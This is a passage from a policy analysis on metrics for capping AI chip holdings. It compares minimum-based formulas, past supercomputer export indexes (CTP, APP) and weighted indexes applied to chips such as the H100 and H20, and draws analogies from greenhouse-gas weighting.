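Chip designers can respond to a limit by improving whatever it leaves out. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) examines how much performance they could recover this way under US limits on TPP, device bandwidth (the interconnect condition of 2022) and performance density. It identifies which chip features the rules restrict, then searches the compliant designs for those that run language models best. Such a search involves varying the features a designer controls, discarding combinations that break the rules and estimating the performance of the rest. Ning and Wentzlaff had already worked on such estimates in *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a framework for evaluating hardware designs for inference, including designs that nobody has built.

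Ning and Wentzlaff's optimized designs performed 4% better than a restricted chip in prefill, when a chip reads the prompt, and 27% better in decoding, when it generates text. The roofline model may explain the difference. The bottleneck is arithmetic speed in prefill and memory bandwidth in decoding. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction. TPP limits arithmetic speed directly, so a designer can gain little in prefill except by using the permitted speed more fully. None of the three limits covers memory bandwidth, a gap that NVIDIA also used with the H20.

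Ning and Wentzlaff also measured how well different metrics predict a chip's performance. Adding architectural constraints to the existing metrics made the distributions of performance up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical compute alone, which means that chips that look alike under a combined metric also perform much more alike. The figure measures the precision of the prediction, not the chips' speed or the effectiveness of a rule based on the metric.

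The roofline can illustrate how such a large number might arise. Suppose a group of designs all have a TPP just below 4,800, or 300 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, and memory bandwidths from 1 to 4 TB/s. At 20 operations per byte, their attainable speeds run from 20 to 80 trillion FLOP/s, a spread of 60 trillion, so TPP is a very poor guide to how fast they generate text. If a rule also limits memory bandwidth to between 1.9 and 2.1 TB/s, the speeds run from 38 to 42 trillion, and the spread is 15 times narrower. A spread 42.4 times narrower would be about 1.4 trillion. At 300 operations per byte, however, every one of these designs reaches 300 trillion FLOP/s, and limiting the bandwidth does not narrow the spread. The benefit of a second metric therefore depends on the task, which is a reason to take the "up to" seriously.

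The result is good evidence for measuring more than arithmetic speed. It is weaker evidence on how to combine the measurements, because a conjunctive threshold and a minimum-based formula could both use the same ones. Ning and Wentzlaff's proposal is closer to a conjunctive threshold. They favour rules based on architectural features, and argue that such rules could replace the test of whether a manufacturer markets a chip for data centres. Policymakers could then specify gaming chips whose architecture limits their AI performance.

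### Idle surplus

The best argument for a minimum-based formula is that it tracks the computing a party can use. On a training task with 300 operations per byte, an H200 and an H100 both reach 989 trillion FLOP/s. If a treaty set separate limits at the level of a fleet of H100s, a party that replaced such a fleet one for one with H200s would exceed the memory-bandwidth limit by 43%, although its training runs would finish no sooner. Under a minimum-based formula that used a training task as its reference, the party's score would stay the same. Parties often have innocent reasons for such an imbalance, such as a newer product with more memory or a network that arrived late, so a rule that punished every surplus would produce many trivial violations.

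But a surplus is idle only until its owner adds the missing input. The lowest ratio shows what a party can do now, and the second-lowest shows what it could do after fixing one shortage. For a fleet with ratios of 1.3, 0.8 and 0.6, more interconnect can raise the score from 0.6 to 0.8 at most, because memory capacity then limits it. A fleet with ratios of 10, 10 and 0.6 has the same score today, so the treaty would treat it identically, even though more interconnect could raise its score to 10.

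The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chip output is limited mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used in most leading AI chips. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei could remain at around 1% of NVIDIA's computing output through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, it would reach about 11%. Output rises roughly in proportion to the scarce input, as it would under a minimum-based formula, so an inspector who scored Huawei by its memory would see an elevenfold jump after a few large shipments. Epoch AI expects the constraint to shift towards the performance of Huawei's chips by 2028, as Chinese memory production grows.

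How fast a party can fill a gap depends on which input is scarce. HBM sits beside the processor in the same package, connected by thousands of tiny wires, so the owner of a finished chip can't add more. IFP notes that the H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, but the H100 has five stacks of memory and the H200 has six more advanced ones, a choice made in the factory. Network equipment and power supplies are much easier to add later. Ignoring surplus arithmetic is therefore riskier when interconnect is scarce than when memory is, at least for a single chip.

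### Splitting and pooling hardware

A minimum also gives different answers depending on how the hardware is divided into units. If one unit has inputs of (10, 1) and another has (1, 10), measured as ratios to the limit, each scores 1 and their scores add up to 2. Counted as one unit, they have inputs of (11, 11) and score 11.

This can only go one way. For units (a, b) and (c, d),

min(a, b) + min(c, d) ≤ min(a + c, b + d)

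because the left side is at most a + c and also at most b + d. Dividing hardware into smaller units never raises the total score, and it lowers the score whenever the units are lopsided in opposite directions. A party could put its arithmetic-heavy chips at one site and its memory-heavy chips at another, declare them separately, and connect them later.

One remedy is to add up each input over the party's whole fleet before taking the minimum, but in the example this gives 11, which may be too high. An H100 reads its own memory at 3.35 TB/s but exchanges data with other chips at only 0.9 TB/s, counting both directions, so one chip can't use another's memory at full speed. The usable total is between 2 and 11, depending on how well the owner can divide the work.

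For language models, the owner can divide the work quite well by running prefill and decoding on different chips. Patel and Singh cite two 2024 systems that do this, Splitwise and DistServe, and Davies and colleagues describe separate prefill and decoding servers as common in modern deployments. Suppose a party owns one H100 and one H20, and each job needs 989 trillion operations of prefill at 300 operations per byte and 80 trillion operations of decoding at 20 operations per byte. If each chip handles whole jobs, the H100 takes 2.19 seconds per job and the H20 takes 7.68, so together they finish 0.59 jobs per second. If the H100 does all the prefill and the H20 all the decoding, each stage takes one second and the pair finishes one job per second, or 71% more. The calculation ignores the time needed to pass the key-value cache between the chips, and the mix of work is favourable because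 it keeps both chips busy. The gain comes entirely from reorganizing the work, and because neither chip's specifications change, the sum of their scores stays the same under any single reference task.

### Workloads and chips that change

Manufacturers now design chips for one stage or the other. According to the LessWrong post, NVIDIA's Rubin CPX platform assigns the two stages to different processors and gets much more use out of the same peak specifications. Huawei has split its Ascend 950 into two products with the same compute die. Epoch AI lists the 950PR, meant for prefill, at 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the 950DT at 4 TB/s. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, where bandwidth matters more.

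If the reference task is decoding, a minimum-based formula would count a 950PR as 0.4 of a 950DT. The 750,000 units of the 950PR that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026 would then count as 300,000 units of the 950DT, even though the two chips have the same peak arithmetic speed for prefill. If the reference task is prefill, the formula would count the two chips equally and would not reflect the 950DT's advantage in decoding.

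The balance between the stages is also shifting. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek's deployment of its V3 model uses ten times as many servers for decoding as for prefill. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that AI agents need far more inference because they work through long tasks instead of answering single questions, and that automated AI research will too. If so, a reference task based on training, which made sense for the 2022 rule, would underrate the H20 and similar chips more each year. Negotiators could update the task, but each update would change every party's score and reopen the bargaining.

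Some newer chips don't fit the formula's inputs. The processor made by the US company Groq keeps its data in memory built into the chip. *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that it has no HBM bandwidth but can move data at 150 TB/s. If a treaty measured only HBM, a minimum would give this chip a score of zero, and a party could own any number of them. A broader definition of memory would fix that, but it would make such chips look extremely powerful unless the formula also included capacity. Davies and colleagues model a similar design with 512 megabytes per chip. At 8 bits per parameter, holding a 70-billion-parameter model would take at least 137 of those chips.

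The post concludes that no single measure can cover such different architectures, and proposes a separate model for each type. A treaty could instead keep one formula, apply it to several reference tasks, and count each party's highest score. This would avoid undercounting the H20, which scores 0.15 of an H100 on the training task but 1.19 on the decoding task.

Taken far enough, though, that approach turns the minimum into a conjunctive threshold. Let P₀ and B₀ be the limits on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, and let r be the higher of a fleet's two ratios to them. Then P is at most r × P₀ and B is at most r × B₀, so for every intensity I

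min(P, B × I) ≤ r × min(P₀, B₀ × I)

No task can give the fleet a score above r. A task with a low enough intensity measures only memory bandwidth, and one with a high enough intensity measures only arithmetic speed, so one of the two always gives a score of exactly r. The highest score over all tasks is therefore max rᵢ, the score of the conjunctive threshold, and two well-chosen reference tasks are enough to reach it. The result holds for mixed fleets if P and B are the totals over all chips, and those totals don't depend on how a party divides its hardware among sites. The drawback is that idle surplus counts again, so a party with plenty of memory bandwidth and little arithmetic speed would reach the cap on memory bandwidth alone.

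## Supercomputer export controls since 1991: a weighted index in force

In a weighted index, every resource adds to the score according to its weight, so a surplus of one counts without automatically breaching the cap. The United States has used such indexes to control computer exports since August 1991, first Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) and, since April 2006, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with military uses, has also used both. These scores add up contributions from processors, whereas an index for an AI treaty would add up dimensions such as arithmetic speed and memory. They still show how officials chose weights for computing hardware and what happened as the hardware changed.

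### How CTP worked

CTP's unit was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US export control list as it stood in 2001, sets out the calculation. The exporter began with the number of operations per second that each computing element could perform. A computing element was typically one arithmetic unit, so a chip could contain several. An integer addition counted as a third of an operation.

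The exporter then multiplied each rate by an adjustment for word length:

L = 1/3 + (word length in bits) / 96

The adjustment is 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits and 1/2 at 16 bits. (TPP, the later score for AI chips, is harsher on short words and counts a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one.) The result was the element's theoretical performance, TP. Finally, the exporter combined the elements, starting with the fastest:

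CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Elements that shared memory had a coefficient C of 0.75. For elements joined only by data channels, the coefficient was

C = b × min(S / 20, 1)

where S is the total data rate of the element's channels in megabytes (MB) per second. The factor b was 0.75 for elements 2 to 32, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. With fast channels, a machine with 1,000 equal elements therefore scored about 353 times as much as a single one.

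Suppose one processor performs 40 million 64-bit floating-point operations per second and another performs 45 million 32-bit ones, and each has a single computing element. The first has a TP of 40, and the second has a TP of 45 × 2/3 = 30. Their combined score depends on how the manufacturer connects them.

| Connection | min(S / 20, 1) | Coefficient of the second processor | CTP (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
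| Shared memory | – | 0.75 | 62.5 |
| Channel of 40 MB/s | 1 | 0.75 | 62.5 |
| Channel of 10 MB/s | 0.5 | 0.375 | 51.25 |
| Ordinary local network | – | – | 40 and 30, as separate computers |

### The minimum inside the index

The interconnect coefficient contained a minimum, so CTP was a hybrid of a weighted index and a minimum-based formula. A processor's contribution rose in proportion to its channel speed up to 20 MB/s, and faster channels added nothing more. This resembles the interconnect term of the roofline model.

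Unlike the roofline, though, CTP compared the channel with a fixed 20 MB/s regardless of processor speed, so the test became easier to pass with each generation of chips. A 40-MTOPS processor earned full credit with a link that carried one byte for every 2 operations, while a 4,000-MTOPS processor needed only one byte for every 200.

The regulation also exempted elements 2 to 12 from the minimum if their TP was above 50 MTOPS. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market microprocessors were rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so for most small machines the minimum no longer mattered.

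Officials did update a separate limit on interconnect speed. The Wassenaar Arrangement's December 1998 control list, *Computers*, covered equipment for linking computers at more than 80 MB/s. In the US list of 2001, the limit was 1,250 MB/s, almost 16 times as high, but both lists use the same CTP formula, including the 20 MB/s figure.

### Raising the threshold

The score threshold changed much more than the formula's constants. The table lists some of the threshold increases. Its last two rows apply to a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

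| Date | What the threshold determined | Old (MTOPS) | New (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | Which computers counted as supercomputers | 195 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | Which computers needed a licence for most exports | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| August 2000 | Licences for China and similar destinations, civilian buyers | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2002 | Licences for the same destinations, all buyers | 85,000 | 190,000 |

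The first row comes from *Computers* (1994), a rule issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule also revised the instructions for calculating CTP, and stated that this could change whether a given computer needed a licence. The other rows come from two reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), presidents had revised the controls seven times since 1993 and raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold.

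The government set these levels by forecasting what the industry would sell. It chose 28,000 MTOPS because it expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001. It based the 190,000 level on a prediction that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. GAO contacted the companies and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Defense Department officials told GAO that the government had based the level on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's military computing needs.

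Raising the threshold can offset a general rise in speed, but it can't correct an error in the relative weights. Suppose a formula scores ordinary machines at twice their real performance and specialized supercomputers correctly. If officials double the threshold to exempt the ordinary machines, they also exempt supercomputers up to twice as fast as the previous limit. CTP seems to have had roughly this problem, since the Commerce Department later concluded that it overstated the scientific performance of systems built from ordinary processors by up to a factor of two.

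### Clusters that scored as single machines

The zero weight for ordinary networks drew the most criticism. Exporters did not add up processors joined by a local network, so a buyer could import many computers that needed no license and connect them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that users had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, 2.5 times the threshold at the time. It called the control system ineffective and MTOPS "outdated and invalid". The government and industry experts it consulted also objected that the score did not properly account for memory access times, interconnection methods or the speed of a computer's internal data paths.

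It is less clear how much weight clusters should have received. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated in February 2000 that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and that connecting the machines added 10–30% to their cost. On that estimate, a weight of zero was much too low, but full weight would have been too high. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone supercomputers, and GAO itself noted in 2002 that some countries had struggled to build them. The State Department, by contrast, argued that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control.

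A Commerce Department advisory committee considered three replacements, none of which would have solved the problem: a count of processors, a measure based on power consumption and the size of the computer's case, and a standard benchmark. It rejected the power measure because two equally fast computers could get different scores if their cases or disk drives differed.

### Two weights instead of a formula

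The United States and Japan proposed APP in 2005, and the Wassenaar members adopted it unanimously that December. The US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), took effect on 24 April 2006. The new formula is

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

where R is a processor's peak speed in 64-bit floating-point operations and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and they powered many of the supercomputers that the US government most wanted to control. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), or a trillion weighted operations per second.

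The Wassenaar members replaced CTP with an index that had fewer dimensions, largely for administrative reasons. They dropped the adjustment for word length, the integer operations, the falling coefficients and the 20 MB/s minimum. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, short-word operations had become standard in cheap processors as multimedia features, and counting them inflated those chips' scores. The Bureau also found CTP hard to calculate. Officials had considered adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the score, but decided that the alternatives were either hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

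The bureau chose 0.9 for vector machines after looking at their performance on important applications and on Linpack, a standard benchmark. It described 0.3 as a rough approximation of the relative performance of vector and non-vector machines. With these weights and a licensing threshold of 0.75 WT, a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine above 2.5 trillion.

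The worked examples in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) allow a test of how much the weights matter. The Cray XT3, a supercomputer built from ordinary AMD processors, scores 0.00156 WT per processor and crosses 0.75 WT at 481 processors. If the bureau had rounded its rough estimate of the weight to 0.4, the XT3 would have crossed that limit at 361. The Cray X1E, a vector machine, crosses it at 47.

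The treatment of networks matters far more. The guide applies the same zero to clusters that CTP did, so a cluster of four-processor servers joined by Ethernet scores 0.00624 WT however many servers it has. With 256 servers, it has the same total peak speed as an XT3 with 1,024 processors of the same speed, but gets 1/256 of the XT3's score of 1.6 WT. InfiniBand, a fast network now common in AI clusters, also counts as an ordinary network. The zero was partly deliberate, because the reform was meant to focus on machines that governments could still control, and the bureau acknowledged that Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already among the world's 500 fastest systems.

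Manufacturers could also game APP's categories. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs at least eight vector registers (small stores for rows of numbers) with at least 64 elements each. A manufacturer that shortened the registers to 63 elements would cut the chip's weight from 0.9 to 0.3 and probably lose little speed. Under the guide, exporters also rate a computer as shipped, even if the buyer can later pay the manufacturer to unlock more performance. If the buyer does so, the exporter recalculates the score. The 2022 chip rule was stricter on this point.

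### The case for one number without tests

Despite their faults, CTP and APP let an exporter compare very different machines without running a program on either. According to the bureau's guide, such a score must be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as one number. CTP was sometimes hard to calculate because exporters needed confidential design details and experts disagreed about the right value. Exporters can usually calculate APP from just the clock speed, the number of 64-bit results per cycle and the type of processor, all of which manufacturers publish.

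A benchmark would measure performance more directly, but according to the guide, software tuning alone can double a computer's speed on some applications. The industry representatives whom GAO interviewed in 2000 doubted that companies would ever agree on a benchmark, and expected designers to find ways around any that the government chose. The advisory committee noted that even a different operating system would change the result. A theoretical peak avoids these disputes because no software can exceed it.

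In December 1997, a panel of officials, industry representatives and academics found that real performance could differ from the CTP rating by up to a factor of two. The panel still judged the rating adequate for single processors, and recommended reviewing any control measure every two years. Three years later, government and industry experts agreed that CTP was no longer valid.

### Why the formula was slow to change

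The government took more than five years after that verdict to replace CTP, although it raised the threshold several times in the meantime. One obstacle was that Congress had referred to composite theoretical performance by name in a 1997 law, and in 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing the MTOPS metric would require a change in statute. A treaty that put its weights in the main text could face a similar delay, since changing them could require approval from every party's legislature instead of just one. Drafters could put the weights in a technical annex that is easier to amend, but that would give a good deal of power to whoever controls the annex.

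The Wassenaar members approved changes to the computer controls on 1 December 2000, but the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) did not adopt some of them until March 2002. By then the United States had raised its own threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without the other members' consent, while theirs remained at 28,000. The thresholds differed even though all the members used the same formula with the same weights. State Department officials feared that the unilateral increase would make later agreements harder, but the unanimous adoption of APP suggests that the damage was limited.

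A new formula also requires officials to convert every old limit. For several of the lower US thresholds, the Bureau of Industry and Security found a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. It used Intel's 386 processor to convert the 6-MTOPS limit, which became 0.00001 WT. The result depends on the chip chosen. A vector processor with the same 64-bit speed would have given a limit three times as high before rounding. In a treaty with binding caps, the parties would probably bargain as hard over the reference chip as over the weights.

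The record is weaker evidence on how a mutual cap would work. These were licensing rules for sellers, which scored one computer at a time and did not limit what any Wassenaar member could own. The buyers had no say in the weights. Pressure came mainly from manufacturers who wanted higher thresholds, and an industry coalition's letter prompted the January 2002 increase. Parties to a cap would argue over their own hardware, and each would want low weights for whatever it had most of. The thousandfold rise in the export threshold also doesn't show that a cap would have to rise as quickly. Officials raised the threshold because they thought controls on widely available computers were futile, whereas a cap on total holdings could stay fixed as computers became faster.

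### APP today

APP is still in force. US export regulations require licence applications for computers to state it, according to the text that CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade rules, last checked in August 2026. *Classification Details*, an online summary of the control list, also shows a licence exception for digital computers that is named after APP. The threshold has risen since 2006, as it did under CTP. The Wassenaar members agreed to an increase in December 2009, and the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted it.

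For AI hardware, however, APP is nearly useless, because it gives no weight to operations shorter than 64 bits and AI chips do most of their work at 16 bits or fewer. A chip that could not perform 64-bit arithmetic would have an APP of zero, whatever its TPP. NVIDIA's cut to the H800's 64-bit speed also lowers its APP. Counting only 64-bit operations made sense in 2006, when officials were thinking of weapons design and other scientific computing, but a change in the main use of computers can invalidate a weight.

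## A weighted index applied to current AI chips

A weighted index for AI hardware could start with arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the two dimensions that matter most in training and text generation. With the H100 as the reference chip and w as the weight on arithmetic speed, a chip's score is

score = w × (arithmetic speed / 989) + (1 − w) × (memory bandwidth / 3.35)

An H100 scores 1 whatever the weight. An H20, which has about 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, scores 0.8 × 0.150 + 0.2 × 1.194 = 0.36 if w is 0.8, and 0.99 if w is 0.2. The table shows the five reference chips' scores on an arithmetic-heavy index (w = 0.8) and a memory-heavy one (w = 0.2), and how many of each chip a party could own under a cap of 100,000 units. The scores and chip counts are calculated from published specifications using unrounded ratios.

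| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Score, w = 0.8 | Chips permitted | Score, w = 0.2 | Chips permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.09 | 92,000 | 1.35 | 74,000 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.36 | 279,000 | 0.99 | 102,000 |
| MI325X | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.42 | 71,000 | 1.70 | 59,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 124,000 | 0.92 | 109,000 |

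The choice of weights matters far more for the H20 than for the other chips. As w falls from 1 to 0, the H20's score rises eightfold, from 0.15 to 1.19, while no other score in the table rises by more than 43%. The H20 scores higher than an H100 only if w is below 0.19.

This is a simple sensitivity test. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends testing any index by varying the weights, the formula and the list of indicators to see which choices affect the result most. Negotiators of an AI treaty would need to run the test on the chips each party actually has, because two parties with balanced chips could agree on weights more easily than a party with many H20s could.

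### What a party would buy

Under the arithmetic-heavy index, a party that mainly wanted to run models would buy H20s. Its 279,000 chips would have 3.3 times the memory bandwidth of 100,000 H100s and 0.42 times the arithmetic speed. For text generation at 20 operations per byte, where memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, this fleet would have 3.3 times the output of the H100s according to the roofline model. Under the memory-heavy index, the advantage shrinks to 21%.

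A party under such a cap generally does best by buying whatever adds the most capability per unit of score. Because the index is a sum, this usually means buying only one type of chip for any single task. Under the arithmetic-heavy index, at 20 operations per byte, the H20 delivers 223 trillion FLOP/s per unit of score, and the next best chip in the table, the H200, delivers 88 trillion. At 300 operations per byte, the H100 comes first with 989 trillion, and the H20 comes last with 413 trillion.

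A party with both kinds of work can gain by mixing chips. Suppose each job takes an H100 one second for prefill and an H20 one second for decoding, as in the earlier example of divided work. An H100 working alone needs 2.19 seconds for the whole job, so 100,000 of them finish about 45,600 jobs per second. The same cap permits about 73,600 pairs of one H100 and one H20. Each pair finishes one job per second, so together they finish roughly 60% more jobs than the H100s alone.

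The weights also limit this kind of gaming. No term in the sum can exceed the cap, so the ratio to the limit for dimension i is at most 1 / wᵢ. With a weight of 0.2 on memory bandwidth, a party can have at most five times the bandwidth of the reference fleet, and with a weight of 0.8 on arithmetic speed, at most 1.25 times its arithmetic speed. A smaller weight sets a looser limit, and a weight of zero sets none. The H20 fleet reaches only 3.3 times the reference bandwidth because each chip's arithmetic speed also counts toward the cap, but a manufacturer could get closer to five by disabling more of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

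### Scores that already contain weights

H100-equivalents are an index with all the weight on arithmetic speed. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a party could own 668,000 H20s, which together have almost eight times the memory bandwidth of 100,000 H100s.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) likewise counts national chip production in "B300-equivalents", after NVIDIA's flagship chip of that year. On processing performance alone, it rates the B30A, a half-sized B300 intended for China, at more than 12 times the H20. IFP also expects the B30A to have at least 25% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. That works out at about 4 TB/s, the same as the H20, so the B30A and H20 would perform about equally well when generating text for a single user.

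TPP itself also weights operations by the bit length of their number format, which assumes that a 4-bit operation is worth half as much as an 8-bit one. IFP warns that this can make comparisons between chip generations misleading, because the formats are not interchangeable in this way for many AI workloads.

The assumption has a large effect on national totals. Measured by TPP, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. In its later study, IFP put the advantage at 21 times if it counted the newest American chips at their 8-bit speed and 49 times at their 4-bit speed. A treaty that aimed for a fixed ratio between two countries would have to settle how to measure computing power before setting either country's cap.

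### Sums and geometric means

Instead of adding the weighted ratios, an index can multiply them:

score = r₁^w × r₂^(1 − w)

This is a weighted geometric mean. The OECD handbook discusses it under compensability, the degree to which a surplus in one dimension can make up for a deficit in another. In a sum, two dimensions trade off at a constant rate, whereas in a geometric mean a country with a very low score in one dimension needs a much higher score in another to make up for it. The handbook therefore favors the geometric mean where an index should reward balance.

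In a hardware cap, the same property has the opposite effect, because parties want a low score. A low ratio in one dimension pulls the geometric mean down, so a lopsided fleet counts for less against the cap. Under the arithmetic-heavy weights, the H20's score falls from 0.36 to 0.23, and the cap permits 441,000 H20s instead of 279,000. A fleet with none of one dimension would score zero, however much it had of the other. A geometric mean is never higher than the weighted sum with the same weights, so a treaty drafter who adopted it to discourage lopsided fleets would make them easier to build.

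The sum, the geometric mean and the other two rules belong to one family of formulas:

score = (Σ wᵢ × rᵢ^p)^(1/p)

A higher exponent p gives the largest ratio more influence. The table shows how many H20s each formula permits under a cap of 100,000 units.

| Formula | Exponent p | H20s permitted, w = 0.8 | H20s permitted, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-based formula | towards −∞ | 668,000 | 668,000 |
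| Geometric mean | towards 0 | 441,000 | 127,000 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 279,000 | 102,000 |
| Root mean square | 2 | 182,000 | 93,000 |
| Conjunctive threshold | towards +∞ | 84,000 | 84,000 |

Negotiators who want to discourage large surpluses should therefore choose an exponent above 1. The root mean square, which squares each ratio before weighting it, would cut the H20 fleet's bandwidth from 3.3 to 2.2 times that of the H100s under the arithmetic-heavy weights. It is also less sensitive to the weights, since the two columns differ by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.7.

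### The case for a sum

Only the plain sum gives the same total however a party groups its hardware. The two units from the earlier example have ratios of (10, 1) and (1, 10). With equal weights, each scores 5.5, and together they score 11 whether inspectors count them separately or as one unit. The geometric mean gives 6.3 when inspectors count the units separately and 11 when they count them as one, so a party could lower its score by splitting its fleet. The root mean square gives 14.2 separately and 11 as one unit, so merging would lower the score. With a sum, each chip model has a fixed score, and inspectors can check a declared fleet with only multiplication and addition.

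A sum also lets one cap cover parties with very different chips, so they don't have to negotiate a separate allowance for each manufacturer. In the arithmetic-heavy index, 100,000 H100s, 124,000 Ascend 910Cs and 71,000 MI325Xs each reach the cap, as would many mixtures of the three. The index also penalizes harmless surpluses less than a conjunctive threshold does. H200s train no faster than H100s on arithmetic-limited tasks, but they have more memory bandwidth, so a conjunctive threshold set at the limits of 100,000 H100s would permit only about 70,000 of them. The arithmetic-heavy index permits 92,000.

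Trading one dimension for another is appropriate only if the treaty's purpose allows it. The OECD handbook advises against both sums and geometric means where a gain in one goal should not make up for a loss in another. The arithmetic-heavy index gives the 279,000 H20s the same score as 100,000 H100s, but the H20s are much less worrying if the parties mainly want to slow the training of larger models, and more worrying if they want to limit how many AI agents a country can run.

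### Dimensions that overlap

Adding dimensions can distort an index if some of them measure nearly the same thing. According to the OECD handbook, if two indicators move together and have weights w₁ and w₂, the thing they both measure has a weight of w₁ + w₂. Power and arithmetic speed have a correlation of 0.98 across five eight-chip servers for which IFP lists both, from the V100 to the B300, taking speed at 8 bits for the three newest and 16 bits for the other two. An index with 0.4 on arithmetic speed, 0.4 on power and 0.2 on memory bandwidth would therefore act much like the arithmetic-heavy index.

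The overlap is only partial, though, because newer chips do more work per watt. A V100 server performs 1 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits and draws up to 3.5 kilowatts, while an A100 server performs 5 quadrillion and draws up to 6.5. Five V100 servers match the A100 server's speed but draw up to 17.5 kilowatts. If the index weights speed and power equally and scores the A100 server as 1, the five V100 servers score (1 + 17.5/6.5) / 2 = 1.85. A party with old chips would use up 85% more of its allowance for the same computing speed. It could lower its score by replacing them with modern ones, so a treaty meant to restrain AI hardware would encourage its members to upgrade.

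Memory capacity and memory bandwidth overlap too, since each stack of memory adds to both. If all five dimensions have equal weights, the two memory dimensions make up 40% of the index. The MI325X then scores 1.75, and the cap permits 57,000 of them. If drafters instead average the two memory ratios first and give memory one quarter of the index, which they could also reasonably call equal weighting, the score is 1.56 and the cap permits 64,000.

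Two indicators can be highly correlated without either being redundant. In the handbook's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 but may still measure different aspects of technology use. Drafters might keep power in an index for another purpose, such as checking declarations, but they should then reduce the weight on arithmetic speed to allow for the overlap.

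### Methane in the greenhouse-gas basket

Climate treaties have used a weighted index for decades. The UN's Kyoto Protocol (1997) gave each participating industrialized country one cap for a basket of greenhouse gases, so a country could choose which gases to cut. Each gas is weighted by its global warming potential, which is the heat a tonne of it traps over a set period relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. *Common metrics*, a history by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), compares such weights to exchange rates.

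Scientists have revised methane's weight several times. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* (2015) lists values of 21, 23, 25 and 28 from successive international assessments. Treaty members used 21 in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period, skipped 23, used 25 in the second period, and now report with 28.

These revisions hardly changed the American totals, because carbon dioxide, whose weight is always 1, makes up more than four fifths of them. EPA calculated that US emissions rose by 6.1% between 1990 and 2013 with the oldest set of weights, 5.9% with the set that puts methane at 25, and 5.5% with the set that puts it at 28. The revisions mattered more for countries where methane is a larger share of emissions. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 March 2013* (2013) calculated each member state's cap for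 emissions outside the carbon market under the old and new weights. Ireland's cap for 2013 rose from 45.2 to 47.2 million tonnes, or 4.6%, while Germany's rose by 1.8%.

The new caps were to apply from the first year in which countries had to report with the new weights, so caps and measured emissions would rise together. Without that adjustment, Ireland would have lost several percent of its allowance without emitting more. Under Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol, a revised weight instead applies only to commitment periods that the members adopt after the revision. Both methods prevent a change in the science from putting a country in breach halfway through a period.

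Both methods would be harder to use in an AI treaty. If the parties reduce the weight on arithmetic speed from 0.8 to 0.7, the H20's score rises from 0.36 to 0.46. A fleet of 279,000 H20s that was exactly at the cap would then score 129,000, while a fleet of H100s would still score 100,000. The European method would raise the H20 owner's cap by 29%. That works when each country's cap is based on its own past emissions, but not in a treaty that gives both sides the same total. Kyoto's method would only delay the problem, because chips stay in service from one period to the next and the H20 owner would start the new period already over its cap.

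The weights for greenhouse gases have a physical basis, but they still depend on a choice of purpose. EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* (2024) lists a weight for methane of 28 over 100 years and 84 over 20 years. The choice of period matters much more than all the scientific revisions combined. EPA also publishes the unweighted tonnes of each gas so that readers can apply other weights. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise declare each hardware dimension separately, which would at least let everyone calculate the effect of a proposed revision.

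### Setting the weights

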